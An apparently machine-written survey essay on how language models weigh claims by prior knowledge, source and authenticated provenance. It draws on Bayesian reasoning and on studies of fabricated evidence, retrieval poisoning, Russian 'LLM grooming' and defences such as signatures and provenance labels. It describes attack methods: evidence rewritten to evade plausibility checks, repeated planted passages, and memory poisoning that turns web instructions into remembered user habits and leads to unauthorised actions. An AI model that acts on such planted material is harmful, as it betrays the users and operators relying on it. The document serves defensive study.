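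Now suppose the site is wrong just as often, but only because an attacker sometimes gains control of it, and the attacker always posts 450°F. Then *v* is 1, the multiplier falls to 9, and the probability comes to about 0.16. The site's reliability and the model's prior are the same as before. An honest misprint would rarely have landed on exactly this number, so the number was good evidence of an honest report. An attacker who wants 450°F produces it every time, which makes the report much weaker evidence. (A person who would give this temperature whether or not it was true provides no evidence at all, and the probability stays at 2%.)

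The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did the same calculation two centuries ago in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn holding a thousand numbers. If the witness has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10. If the witness has staked money on 79, and would name it in one of every nine lies, the probability drops to 9/120.

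Laplace then changed the urn to hold 999 black balls and one white one, and had the same witness report a white ball. The prior is still one in a thousand, but the probability that the report is true is only 9/1008, or less than 1%. With the original urn, a lying witness could have named any of 999 wrong numbers, but here, when a black ball is drawn, the only false colour to report is white. Many of the claims that people plant in models also allow only one wrong answer. The Kansas abortion amendment either passed or failed, so every source that gets the result wrong, honestly or not, gives the same wrong answer. For yes-or-no claims *v* is always 1, and a source's intent can affect the calculation only through its reliability.

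In practice, models follow the rule loosely. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, became more confident when given true evidence but reacted inconsistently to conflicting evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that on arithmetic problems, models gave their own prior only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight it should have.

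### Which side of a clash is wrong

When a document contradicts a model's knowledge, one of them is wrong, and the view depends on it usually being the document. On the questions in *Don't Pick a Winner*, a model's knowledge was a poor guide. Without a document, the open model Qwen3.5-35B answered correctly 43.4% of the time and incorrectly 44.6% of the time.

The researchers scored methods by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With Qwen, methods that followed the document or left the choice to the model scored between 64 and 72 when the document was correct and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Two methods that put the model's memory first lost less on wrong documents, scoring −8 and −2, but they scored only 40 and 1 on correct ones. Any fixed rule has this problem. Its average score changes linearly with the share of documents that are correct, so which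 rule is best depends on that share. A model can't tell the share from a single document, and an attacker who adds pages to the document store changes it.

The size of the clash between a document and the model's own beliefs does not help the model decide which to trust, either. The AdaCAD method measures how far a document shifts the model's probabilities and follows the document more closely when the shift is large. When Llama-3.1-8B read wrong documents, the average shift was almost the same on questions it could answer correctly by itself (0.375) as on questions it could not (0.367). On the questions it could answer, AdaCAD led it to answer wrongly about 70% of the time, compared with 20% when it read the document without AdaCAD.

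The same experiments contain some of the best evidence for the view. The researchers had each model write down what it knew about a question six times before answering, and counted how often each statement appeared, because facts the model knows should recur more consistently than guesses. On questions Qwen could answer unaided, it had answered only 8.2% correctly when reading a wrong document, even with permission to use its own knowledge. With its notes, it answered 67.0% correctly. The full system also used an estimate of how often documents were correct. When the researchers set this estimate to the true proportion, the system beat the best existing method at every mixture of right and wrong documents, by up to 26 points. The advantage disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

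### Facts with support around them

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is one way to test whether it knows the answer, but the results can mislead. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading material to the context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it saw other AI agents agree on Jacob Palis.

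Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact holds up better when the model also knows the facts around it. They took 2,000 facts that do not change over time, with 500 each from natural science, social science, sport, and arts and culture. For each fact they assembled about 7.8 neighbours, such as things one would need to know first or things that follow from it. A model's neighbourhood consistency is the share of correct answers to the main question, multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for the neighbours. (A geometric mean multiplies the values and takes a root, so one badly failed neighbour drags the whole score down.)

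The researchers then took only the facts that a model answered correctly every time, and compared the 35% with the highest scores against the 35% with the lowest. In one test, the model read a conversation in which other agents gave or hinted at a wrong answer. The relative loss of accuracy was as follows.

| Model | Well-supported facts | Poorly supported facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
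| Qwen3-30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Support from related knowledge reduced the damage by between a third and a half. This helps, but a model that abandons one in six well-supported facts because other agents disagree is hardly secure. The gap between the two groups did not consistently shrink or grow with model size in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Asking a model to think step by step sometimes increased its losses, while asking it to reconsider its first answer usually reduced them.

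Some of the misleading material contained no false statements. For instance, if the right answer was Newton, the context might discuss Leibniz accurately and at length, and the model would sometimes answer "Leibniz". Checking such a passage for contradictions would not reveal a problem.

Xu and colleagues also tried to build this kind of support. They taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had not known, then trained it to keep giving the same answers when related or irrelevant text surrounded the question. Its accuracy under the two kinds of pressure averaged 60.6%, against 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The researchers warn that the same technique could protect a mistake from correction. Their score has a related limit as a test for planted claims because it counts correct answers. Someone must already know the truth about each neighbour, and a false belief with a full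 set of false neighbours would score badly even if the model held it firmly.

### Evidence written to fit

An attacker who knows that a model checks claims against its knowledge can write evidence designed to pass the check. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this in *The Facade of Truth*. They had GPT-4.1 turn each of a set of genuine news articles into false claims at three levels of subtlety, producing 4,800 claims in total. GPT-4.1 then drafted evidence for each claim as a planner, flagged anything that conflicted with widely known facts as a reviewer, and rewrote the evidence as a refiner to remove the conflict while keeping its misleading point. The cycle repeated until the reviewer flagged no more conflicts or the process hit a limit.

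The researchers asked other models to rate each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). These are the average ratings from GPT-5.

| Type of false claim | No evidence | First draft | One revision | Three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain falsehood | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.39 | 2.86 |
| True details mixed with invented ones | 1.70 | 1.61 | 3.28 | 3.65 |
| Subtle distortion | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.57 | 3.91 |

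The first drafts of the fabricated evidence barely changed the models' ratings, and they made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical of the subtler claims. One revision to remove conflicts with known facts was enough to make the evidence persuasive. Across all the models tested, ratings rose by an average of 93.0%. One piece of evidence, after three revisions, raised GPT-5's rating by 85.4%. Models also gave different advice after seeing the fabricated evidence, with GPT-5 changing its recommendation in 29% of 800 requests on questions such as whether to get vaccinated. A version of Qwen-turbo that reasoned before answering gave ratings 23.1% higher than the version that did not, perhaps because it used its reasoning to work out how the evidence fitted together.

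Some of this movement was reasonable. The claims concerned news that a model might be unable to check independently, and human experts also judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. A careful reader who sees credible evidence for an unfamiliar claim ought to believe it somewhat more. Prior knowledge still counted, since GPT-5's average for plain falsehoods stayed below the midpoint of the scale even after three revisions. But the revisions removed the signs that a model should look for under the first view.

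*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula that explains the loss. When a claim passes a check, the odds that it is true are multiplied by the share of true claims that pass, divided by the share of false claims that pass. If a plausibility check passes 95% of true claims and 10% of ordinary false ones, passing it multiplies the odds by 9.5. Wan and colleagues' reviewer rated only 12.6% of the fabricated evidence as having low credibility after two rounds of revision. If the check passes the other 87.4%, the multiplier is about 1.09, so passing barely raises the odds. The formula also assumes that the check's mistakes are independent of how the claims were produced, which cannot hold when the attacker has practised on a similar model.

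In Wan and colleagues' own defence, a second model reads the evidence first and adds a warning about what the writer seems to be trying to achieve, rather than looking for factual errors. Belief in the false claims fell by an average of 31.8% when GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings and 11.0% when Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, wrote them. Considering the writer's motive makes sense under the Bayesian calculation, which gives less weight to a source with a stake in the claim. But honest writers also assemble evidence to support their claims, and the reported scores cover only false ones, so they do not show how much the warnings would reduce belief in true reports.

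### Surprising news

Real events are often implausible beforehand, as the fall of the Assad government was. A model that accepts only what fits its existing knowledge will do worst on the events people most need it to know about. (How many true corrections models actually reject is a separate question, with its own evidence.)

Defenders of the view can reply that a claim with a low prior needs more evidence but need not be rejected. Laplace gives the example of a hundred dice that all land on the same face. We would not believe one person who reported it, and if we saw it ourselves, we would first rule out a trick and ask what other people had seen. After that we should accept it, however improbable.

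The amount of evidence needed can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. *Don't Pick a Winner* shows that if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer when the probability of being right is above 50% and otherwise abstain. If a wrong answer is nine times as harmful, the threshold rises to 90% by the same reasoning. A claim with a prior of 2% needs evidence that multiplies its odds by 49 to reach the 50% threshold and by 441 to reach the 90% threshold. The report from the recipe site with honest misprints, which multiplied the odds by 90, would therefore be enough if a mistake would only ruin a cake, but a report from a source of the same quality would not be enough to accept that the safe dose of a medicine had doubled.

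Two such sources would be enough for the medicine claim, because each independent report multiplies the odds by 90, and two multiply them by 8,100. If each source would always make this particular claim when wrong, each report multiplies the odds by only 9, and it takes three to raise the probability above 90%. All of these calculations assume that the sources err independently. Laplace likewise required that agreeing witnesses have no secret arrangement. If one person wrote all three pages, the second and third add no evidence, however well they fit with what the model knows.

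## The view that a model should weigh a claim by its source

Most people who believe that germs cause disease have never seen one under a microscope. They believe it because other people told them, and they learned early in life whom to listen to. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, summarises the research on children. After preschoolers watch one person name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly, they prefer the accurate person's names for objects they have never seen. Four-year-olds notice which of two people is right more often. Children also distinguish people who were right on their own from those who had help, and they expect a specialist's knowledge to have limits.

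According to the second view, a language model should treat its sources in the same way. A model can use a source's track record even when it knows nothing about the subject, so the view is most useful for new claims that the model can't check against what it already knows. In the Bayesian calculation, the track record supplies the source's reliability, *r*.

### Using a track record

Models can use a source's track record if someone shows it to them. Guan gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a twenty-week log of river forecasts by two residents of an invented village. One resident had been right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. When the better forecaster endorsed a new forecast, the models rated it 15.5 to 41.1 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, than when the worse one did.

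Guan then had the forecasters explain other events in the village. Five models gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more credit for explanations involving hidden natural causes, such as a fever from the goat pens, though the log contained only river levels. They gave almost no extra credit for explanations that blamed spirits. People limit a specialist's authority in roughly the same way, although someone who forecasts rivers well may know nothing about diseases from goats.

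Models often neglect a source's track record when they have other evidence. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), Zhou, Song and colleagues showed small models the answers that two other AI agents had given to five earlier problems, then the agents' answers and reasoning on a new one. One agent was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained the models with rewards for correct answers, then swapped the agents' behaviour so that the one with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so it had mostly been judging the new answers themselves.

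Zhou and colleagues fixed this by splitting the task in two. The model first saw only the agents' past answers and wrote a profile of each agent. It then received the profiles and the new problem, without the old answers. When the researchers also rewarded the Qwen model for naming the reliable agent, it solved every test problem in mathematics and coding, provided it could see the agents' reasoning. Larger models benefited without extra training. In a test with four agents, three of which gave wrong answers on purpose, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 90% to 100% on 40 hard science questions.

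The profiles also created a weakness. When the researchers made the trusted agent give wrong answers, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%. Zhou and colleagues warn that a source with a good history may later fail or fall under someone else's control. An attacker could build that history deliberately, by publishing accurate recipes for years before posting the one false temperature.

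### What training teaches about sources

Most claims come without a record of their source's past accuracy, so a model would have to learn from its training text which sources are reliable. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether models can do this. They used labels with no prior meaning, so any trust in a label had to come from the experiment.

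The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with random strings. "Definitions" linked strings to people, and each began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. The researchers then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

1. In the first stage, the model learned from definitions along with questions and answers about the same people. If a definition had the reliable tag, the answers fitted it. For example, the definition said that *xyz* was Cleopatra, and a separate example said that *xyz* had been a queen. If a definition had the unreliable tag, the answers never fitted the person it named.
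2. In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new strings, some with each tag, and no questions at all. These definitions were all correct, so the tag was the only sign of which to believe.

When the researchers then asked about the new strings, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with fresh strings, so the tag had changed how much the model learned from a new text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains this as a kind of inference, in which the model works out from its training data that one source is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider several mechanisms but do not settle on one.

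Learned trust can also outweigh evidence. In one variation, the reliable tag was right for 95% of the people instead of all of them. The model then absorbed the reliable tag's false definitions more than the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. Someone who could write under a trusted label would therefore have an advantage over an honest source without one.

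When the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. This result remains unexplained, though perhaps the first stage mainly taught the model to distrust the unreliable tag. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the unseen one. All of these experiments used artificial data, and nobody has shown how strong the effect is in the training of a commercial model.

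A model can learn about a source only if the text identifies it, which developers can ensure by adding each document's web address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used addresses because they take no extra work to collect and identify a source more precisely than a general category does. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained without them on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference in that study, though *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality scores help if they are finely graded. These experiments measured how fast models learned. They suggest that models use addresses, but a model could do that by learning what kind of text to expect from a site, without learning to believe one site over another.

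Slocum and colleagues looked for trust of this kind in their own experiments and found very little. They took the documents they had used to implant false facts and had Claude revise them in four ways:

- crediting the claims to well-known people and institutions
- crediting them to believable but invented ones
- removing all names and affiliations
- replacing technical language with everyday words

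The first three versions implanted the false facts equally well. Everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but the rewriting had also made the documents more generic, so the researchers could not tell which change was responsible. It mattered much more that the documents agreed with the false story and stated it directly.

The two experiments are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags predicted perfectly which definitions would be useful, whereas a famous name in ordinary text predicts much less, since anyone can write that a famous university supports a claim. Slocum and colleagues' model also saw thousands of documents that agreed with one another, and no rival source disputed them during fine-tuning. An attacker who poisons training data with anonymous documents may therefore succeed as well as one who borrows the names of experts.

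### The same claim under different labels

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured how much a source label matters when it appears in the context with a claim. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984, then told the model that a certain news site gave a certain figure and asked again. The 132 sites were real, and earlier researchers had combined several sets of ratings into a reliability score for each.

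A model that weighed sources properly would change its answer more when the figure came from a reliable site. In matched comparisons, the models did so 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The size of the change correlated at 0.03 with a site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models did no better on this measure, though the newest model in the study was GPT-5. Telling two of the models that the figure came from a web search, and not just from the user, made little difference.

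The models could rate the sites more accurately than their belief updates suggested. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site before answering, the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published scores. The models' updates had a moderate correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.089 with the published scores. The models misjudged many sites and only partly used their own ratings. The researchers recommend asking for a rating first as an easy improvement.

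Models can also be influenced by sources that deserve no weight. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user's dog thinks the answer is C. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the multiplier from the Bayesian rule becomes

3*r* / (1 − *r*)

For a source that is right 25% of the time, this equals 1, so the hint should have no effect. A source that is right less often makes the suggested answer less likely, and one that is never right rules it out. Two small models moved substantially toward the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or 0%. They could use negative information, since they moved away from an option when the hint said it was not the answer, but they failed to infer it from the source's accuracy. A hint from a professor influenced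 the models more than one from a dog, but a hint from a friend had about the same influence as the dog's. Even a hint from an openly malicious source moved the models slightly toward the suggested answer, and a warning not to trust the source reduced a hint's effect without removing it. The models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more careful.

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, gave two small medical models a scan, a yes-or-no question and a short piece of reasoning in which one clinical detail had been altered to support a different answer. They varied only the label on the reasoning. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

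| Label on the altered text | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Your own earlier finding | 18.4% | 45.9% |
| Evidence | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| A senior radiologist's note | 26.8% | 46.1% |
| A medical student's note | 25.3% | 42.5% |

LLaVA-Med treated text from the radiologist and the student alike, but discounted text presented as its own much more. MedGemma gave slightly more weight to the radiologist than to the student and did not discount text presented as its own. Strangely, LLaVA-Med followed text labelled only "Evidence" more often than text attributed to a senior specialist. A hospital that labelled its notes by author could not assume that either model would use the labels as a doctor would.

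A source label can also affect how a model judges a claim because the label suits the claim's wording. Guan had models rate grand-sounding but meaningless statements. Most models rated New Age statements as more credible from a spiritual leader than from a scientist, whereas people in an earlier study had preferred the scientist. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, the spiritual leader lost credibility in every test. It makes sense to trust physicists on physics, but these models were matching a job title to a vocabulary, and an attacker can choose both. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) raises a similar concern that someone could exploit what image-reading models have learned about the credibility of news brands to make false content look respectable.

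Telling a model which source to ignore does not fully work. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models summarised a subject from a reliable source and an unreliable one, with instructions to disregard the unreliable one. None kept it out of their summaries completely. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models defer more to human experts than to other language models, but cautions that such experiments test how a model responds to a phrase like "experts say", not whether it has learned which experts are usually right.

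### Rankings that repetition can reverse

Labels have a clearer effect when two sources contradict each other and the model has no knowledge of its own. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or organisation. The models chose between the two answers, first without sources and then with each table credited to an invented source. The researchers measured a preference as the change in probability:

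preference = Pr(answer A | tables with sources) − Pr(answer A | tables without sources)

The researchers ran every test in both orders, because models tend to favour one position. Every model ranked the four types of source consistently, and 11 of the 13 placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, then named people and social media accounts. The models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

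Repeating a claim was enough to overturn models' ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways. When two accounts supplied identical tables, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, and the average preference moved by 33.9 points. When a single table named both accounts as its source, the models stayed with the government's answer, and the preference moved by only 6.2 points. When one account's table appeared twice, the models switched again, and the preference moved by 30.0 points. Repeating the table therefore influenced the models much more than naming a second source did.

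Instructions to assess the sources and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small model, on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a table appeared once or twice. They trained it to give both prompts the probabilities that the original model had given the version without repetition. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repeating an unsourced claim that contradicted a government source from 45.9 points to 9.6, a cut of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training examples had included only newspapers and named people, so the improvement extended to new types of source.

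The remedy has so far worked on one small model that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. In this experiment, software could also have deleted the duplicate tables. Deleting duplicates is harder on the web, where copies differ in wording and layout.

Schuster and colleagues do not recommend the ranking. They point out that special interests can capture institutions, and that a person from a marginalised group may know more about an issue than the authorities do. Expertise can also reverse the order, as in a 1951 study where Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than a Russian newspaper.

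### Poisoned document stores

Retrieval lets an attacker exploit repetition with little effort. The attacker writes several passages that a search will return for a chosen question, each with the same wrong answer, and publishes them where the software searches. If a bakery's assistant reads ten passages about cakes and three give the oven temperature as 450°F, the model may follow those three.

One type of defence prevents the passages from reinforcing one another. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes a system called RobustRAG that has the model answer from each passage in isolation and then combines the answers, most simply by a vote. In the bakery example, the three planted passages produce three votes for 450°F and the other seven produce seven for 350°F. However persuasive a planted passage is, it can change only its own vote. If an attacker replaces *k* passages, the leading answer loses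 at most *k* votes and its rival gains at most *k*, so a lead of more than 2*k* votes is safe. However, a model that reads one passage at a time cannot answer a question that depends on combining facts from two.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) also guarantees a limit on how far planted passages can shift the combined result. It requires the system to keep a minimum accuracy, because otherwise a system could resist every attack by refusing every question.

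Guarantees of this kind depend on how many passages the attacker controls. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes documents that stand out in a model's internal representations, and its guarantee holds only if most of the retrieved documents come from someone other than the attacker. If an attacker writes six of the ten passages, the other four become the outliers. A large document store makes it harder for an attacker to gain a majority, and a comparison of 13 attacks and 7 defences found that adding documents made the attacks less effective.

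Developers of these defences disagree about what similarity between documents means. *CrEst* (2025) treats a document as more credible if it resembles the others that the search returned. This suits attacks that plant a few passages among many honest ones, because the planted passages will look unusual. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar documents and removes groups that look coordinated, which suits attacks that plant enough passages to look like a consensus. *GuardRAG* can miss an attack that uses only a few documents, and it may remove honest documents that are closely related, such as fifty newspapers' copies of the same news agency report.

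### Many sites and one author

Agreement between sources is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Suppose a site that is right 90% of the time has reported that a law passed. A second site, just as reliable, then reports the same. Let *c* be the probability that the second site simply copied the first. For a yes-or-no claim, the second report multiplies the odds by

(*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*) / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*))

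If the second site certainly did its own reporting, *c* is 0 and its report multiplies the odds by 9. If there is an even chance that it copied, the multiplier is about 1.7. At a 90% chance, it is about 1.09, so the second report adds almost no evidence.

Too much agreement among sources can be a sign of copying, because even honest sources make mistakes. If 150 independent sites were each right 90% of the time, the chance of all of them reporting a true claim correctly would be about one in seven million.

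A network of about this size exists. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes the Pravda network as around 150 seemingly independent websites, run from Moscow, that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Meduza (2025) reports that the sites write nothing themselves and republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. Pulse-Z cites Institute for Strategic Dialogue research that found the network published up to 23,000 articles a day in May, compared with about 6,000 a day in 2024.

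According to Riddle Russia, researchers at the American Sunlight Project found that the sites had almost no real visitors and concluded that the network exists mainly to get its material into AI systems. People who study this tactic call it LLM grooming. It could work through retrieval or through the training data of later models.

The most widely quoted evidence that it works comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard questioned ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, about 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods more than 33% of the time, according to The Japan Times.

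NewsGuard chose stories that it knew the network had promoted, so this figure does not measure how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in ordinary use. The test also could not identify where a chatbot got a story. The network copies its articles from elsewhere, so a chatbot might have found the same claim in the original state media. If few reliable outlets had covered a story, a search might return the network's pages because there was little else to find. The Australian university UTS (2025) asked whether Russia is succeeding or whether the alarm is a moral panic.

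In April 2026, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* reported an audit of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The audit found the network's articles there, and signs that language models had absorbed some of them. DFRLab calls this early evidence. Developers filter such archives before training, and an article's presence there does not show that a model believes it.

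To discount these sites properly, a model would need to know that they belong to one network. It could then apply the Bayesian rule and treat the network as roughly one source, as reliable as the state media it copies. But the sites use 150 different names and do not reveal who runs them, and an attacker can just as easily put a trusted newspaper's name on a page.

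## The view that only provenance fixed outside the text can be trusted

According to the third view, a model should ignore any origin a text claims for itself and rely only on authenticated provenance, such as a signature. A newspaper's good record, for example, is no reason to believe a page that merely carries the newspaper's name. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis also describe role-based provenance, which is a message's position in the conversation, such as the slot for a tool's output. It can be as weak as a claimed origin or nearly as strong as an authenticated one, depending on who can write in that slot.

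### When two writers produce the same text

Suppose a bakery's AI assistant reads the line "Reference database: cakes bake at 450°F." The line may come from the bakery's database or from a user who typed it. The model receives the same characters in both cases, so it will treat the line the same way. A more intelligent model would do no better, because the text contains no difference to find. If the model trusts the database more than its users, a user can gain that extra trust by typing the same line.

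Kawada and Kellis also work out what happens when the imitation is imperfect. Let *Q*₁ be the distribution of texts that come from the database and *Q*₀ the distribution of texts that come from users. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. If the two origins are equally likely, the lowest error rate that any method of guessing the origin can reach is

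½ (1 − TV(*Q*₁, *Q*₀))

Suppose the database always uses one format, and 20% of users' messages happen to use it too. TV is then 0.8, and the best possible method is wrong 10% of the time. But an attacker will use the database's format every time. If all the users are such attackers, TV falls to 0 and the error rate rises to 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

The distance also limits how much more a model can trust the real database than its imitators. On average, the difference is at most TV multiplied by the gap between the most and the least trust the model ever gives, so the model trusts a perfect imitator as much as the real database. Imitating a source does make models easier to persuade. In nine models, Kawada and Kellis found that users persuaded the model of a wrong answer more often by writing that their calculator had shown it than by saying they believed it, with a median difference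 of about 18 percentage points.

### Tags and signatures

A message authentication code solves this problem by making the check depend on both the text and a secret key that the sender and the checker share. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, then sends the tag with the message. The checker repeats the computation and rejects the message if the tags differ.

A toy version shows why an outsider cannot produce the tag. Suppose the database sends only oven temperatures in tens of degrees, and the secret key is a pair of numbers from 0 to 100, in this case 17 and 58. The rule is

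tag = (17 × message + 58) mod 101

where "mod 101" means the remainder after dividing by 101. For 350°F the message is 35. The sum comes to 653, which leaves a remainder of 47, so the database sends 35 with the tag 47. An attacker who intercepts this wants to change the message to 45. The right tag would be 15, but the attacker doesn't know the key. Exactly 101 keys would have given 35 the tag 47, and each of them gives 45 a different tag. The attacker can only guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of success.

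This toy key is safe for only one message, but practical codes can protect many messages with one key. With a 128-bit tag, a guess succeeds less than once in 10³⁸ attempts. Users can then almost never produce a message with a valid tag, so TV is close to 1 and the error rate is close to 0.

A digital signature does the same job with two keys. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This suits a newspaper that thousands of assistants read, because the assistants don't need to hold a secret key.

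Software outside the conversation has to do the checking. It must pass the result to the model through a channel that outsiders cannot write to, because anyone could type "signature valid" in an ordinary message. It also needs a defence against replay, in which an attacker resends an old message with its genuine tag. A date or single-use number inside the signed message can prevent this.

### Message roles and labels inside the network

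Chat models already have one way to fix provenance outside the text. The software that runs them puts special markers around the system prompt, each user message and each tool's output. If it removes these markers from incoming text, a user cannot create a system message by typing the markers. Developers train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's instructions override the user's, and the user's override anything in a document.

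A role identifies which slot the software filled, but not necessarily who wrote the text. A search tool's output may contain a page by anyone, and the slot itself can strongly influence the model. Kawada and Kellis found that Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, gave its own prior a weight of 0.60 when a user proposed an answer, but 0.00 when the same value arrived as a tool's output. An attacker who gets a number into that slot therefore doesn't have to overcome the model's prior.

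The hierarchy is also a learned habit. In an ordinary network, the operator's instructions and a stranger's web page pass through the same computation, and the model has to work out from the words and markers which to obey. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, changed the computation itself. Their application gives every token one of four labels:

- the operator's instructions
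- the model's own earlier output
- the user's messages and other permitted content
- untrusted outside material

The network adds a learned vector for the label to each token's representation. The label also affects attention, the step that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones. When token *i* draws on token *j*, the attention score is

score = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

The first term is the standard one and depends on content, since *q* and *k* are vectors computed from the two tokens and *d* is the number of entries in each. *B* is a table of 16 numbers, one for each pair of labels *r*. Before training the model against planted instructions, the researchers set a large negative number for each pair in which the model's output or a user's message would draw on untrusted material. The model then uses the scores as exponents, so a penalty of 10, for instance, would divide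 an untrusted token's weight relative to the others by about 22,000. An attacker can choose words that raise the first term but cannot change the label.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models first on ordinary tasks with labels and then on 60,200 examples, about 40% of which contained a planted instruction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B followed planted instructions in three tests.

| Version of the model | Examples like those in training | New classification tasks | New maths problems |
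|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.5% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Same training, no labels | 0.8% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Training and labels | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Training and labels, attention penalty switched off | 72.0% | 89.7% | 67.6% |

Training prevented most of the failures, and the labels removed nearly all of the remaining ones on unfamiliar tasks. With the penalty switched off, the trained model followed planted instructions far more often than the original had, so it had come to depend on the penalty. Its ordinary answers remained about as good as before. A judging model chose them over the original's in 48.8% of comparisons, though in 42.7% for Mistral-7B.

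These results depend on unusually precise labels. In the training examples, Zhang and colleagues labelled only the planted instruction as untrusted and treated the document around it as permitted content. When software fetches a recipe page, no label marks the sentence someone planted. The software could label the whole page untrusted, which would suppress the recipe too, or permitted, which would let the instruction through. The researchers acknowledge that their design suppresses legitimate material in the untrusted class and suggest using finer classes of source.

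### Keeping control separate from data

Other systems leave the network unchanged and restrict what its output can do. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses several of these, including CaMeL, which separates control from data. Suppose a baker asks an assistant to find the price of flour on a supplier's website and email it to the manager. The software fixes the steps and the recipient from the baker's request alone. The price comes from the supplier's page, but nothing written there can add a payment or change the recipient.

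A good reason to enforce such limits outside the model is that a model might understand that a page is untrusted and still act on it. In simulated tasks with tools, *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models can act on false notices they explicitly distrust. Kawada and Kellis saw the same problem in logic puzzles, where models went on to use 93 to 100% of the invalid answers they had rejected when asked to judge them.

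### How stored notes lose their origin

Many assistants save notes from one conversation and use them in later ones. Memory poisoning means planting material in those notes. The assistant usually writes them in its own words, so it can easily lose track of where the material came from. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a web page contains an instruction to resume a workflow during future monitor setup. The assistant saves this as a memory of the user's own workflow, so in a later conversation the web page's instruction looks like the user's habit.

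Xu and colleagues had six small open models write such notes without asking them to track sources. In tests based on banking, travel and office tasks, at least 95.8% of the notes from attacks presented outside material as the user's history or as an approved procedure. In another set of tests, where Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes, 93.3% of attacks later led to an unauthorised action. A filter that checked the notes for prompt injections blocked none of these, because summarising had removed the suspicious wording.

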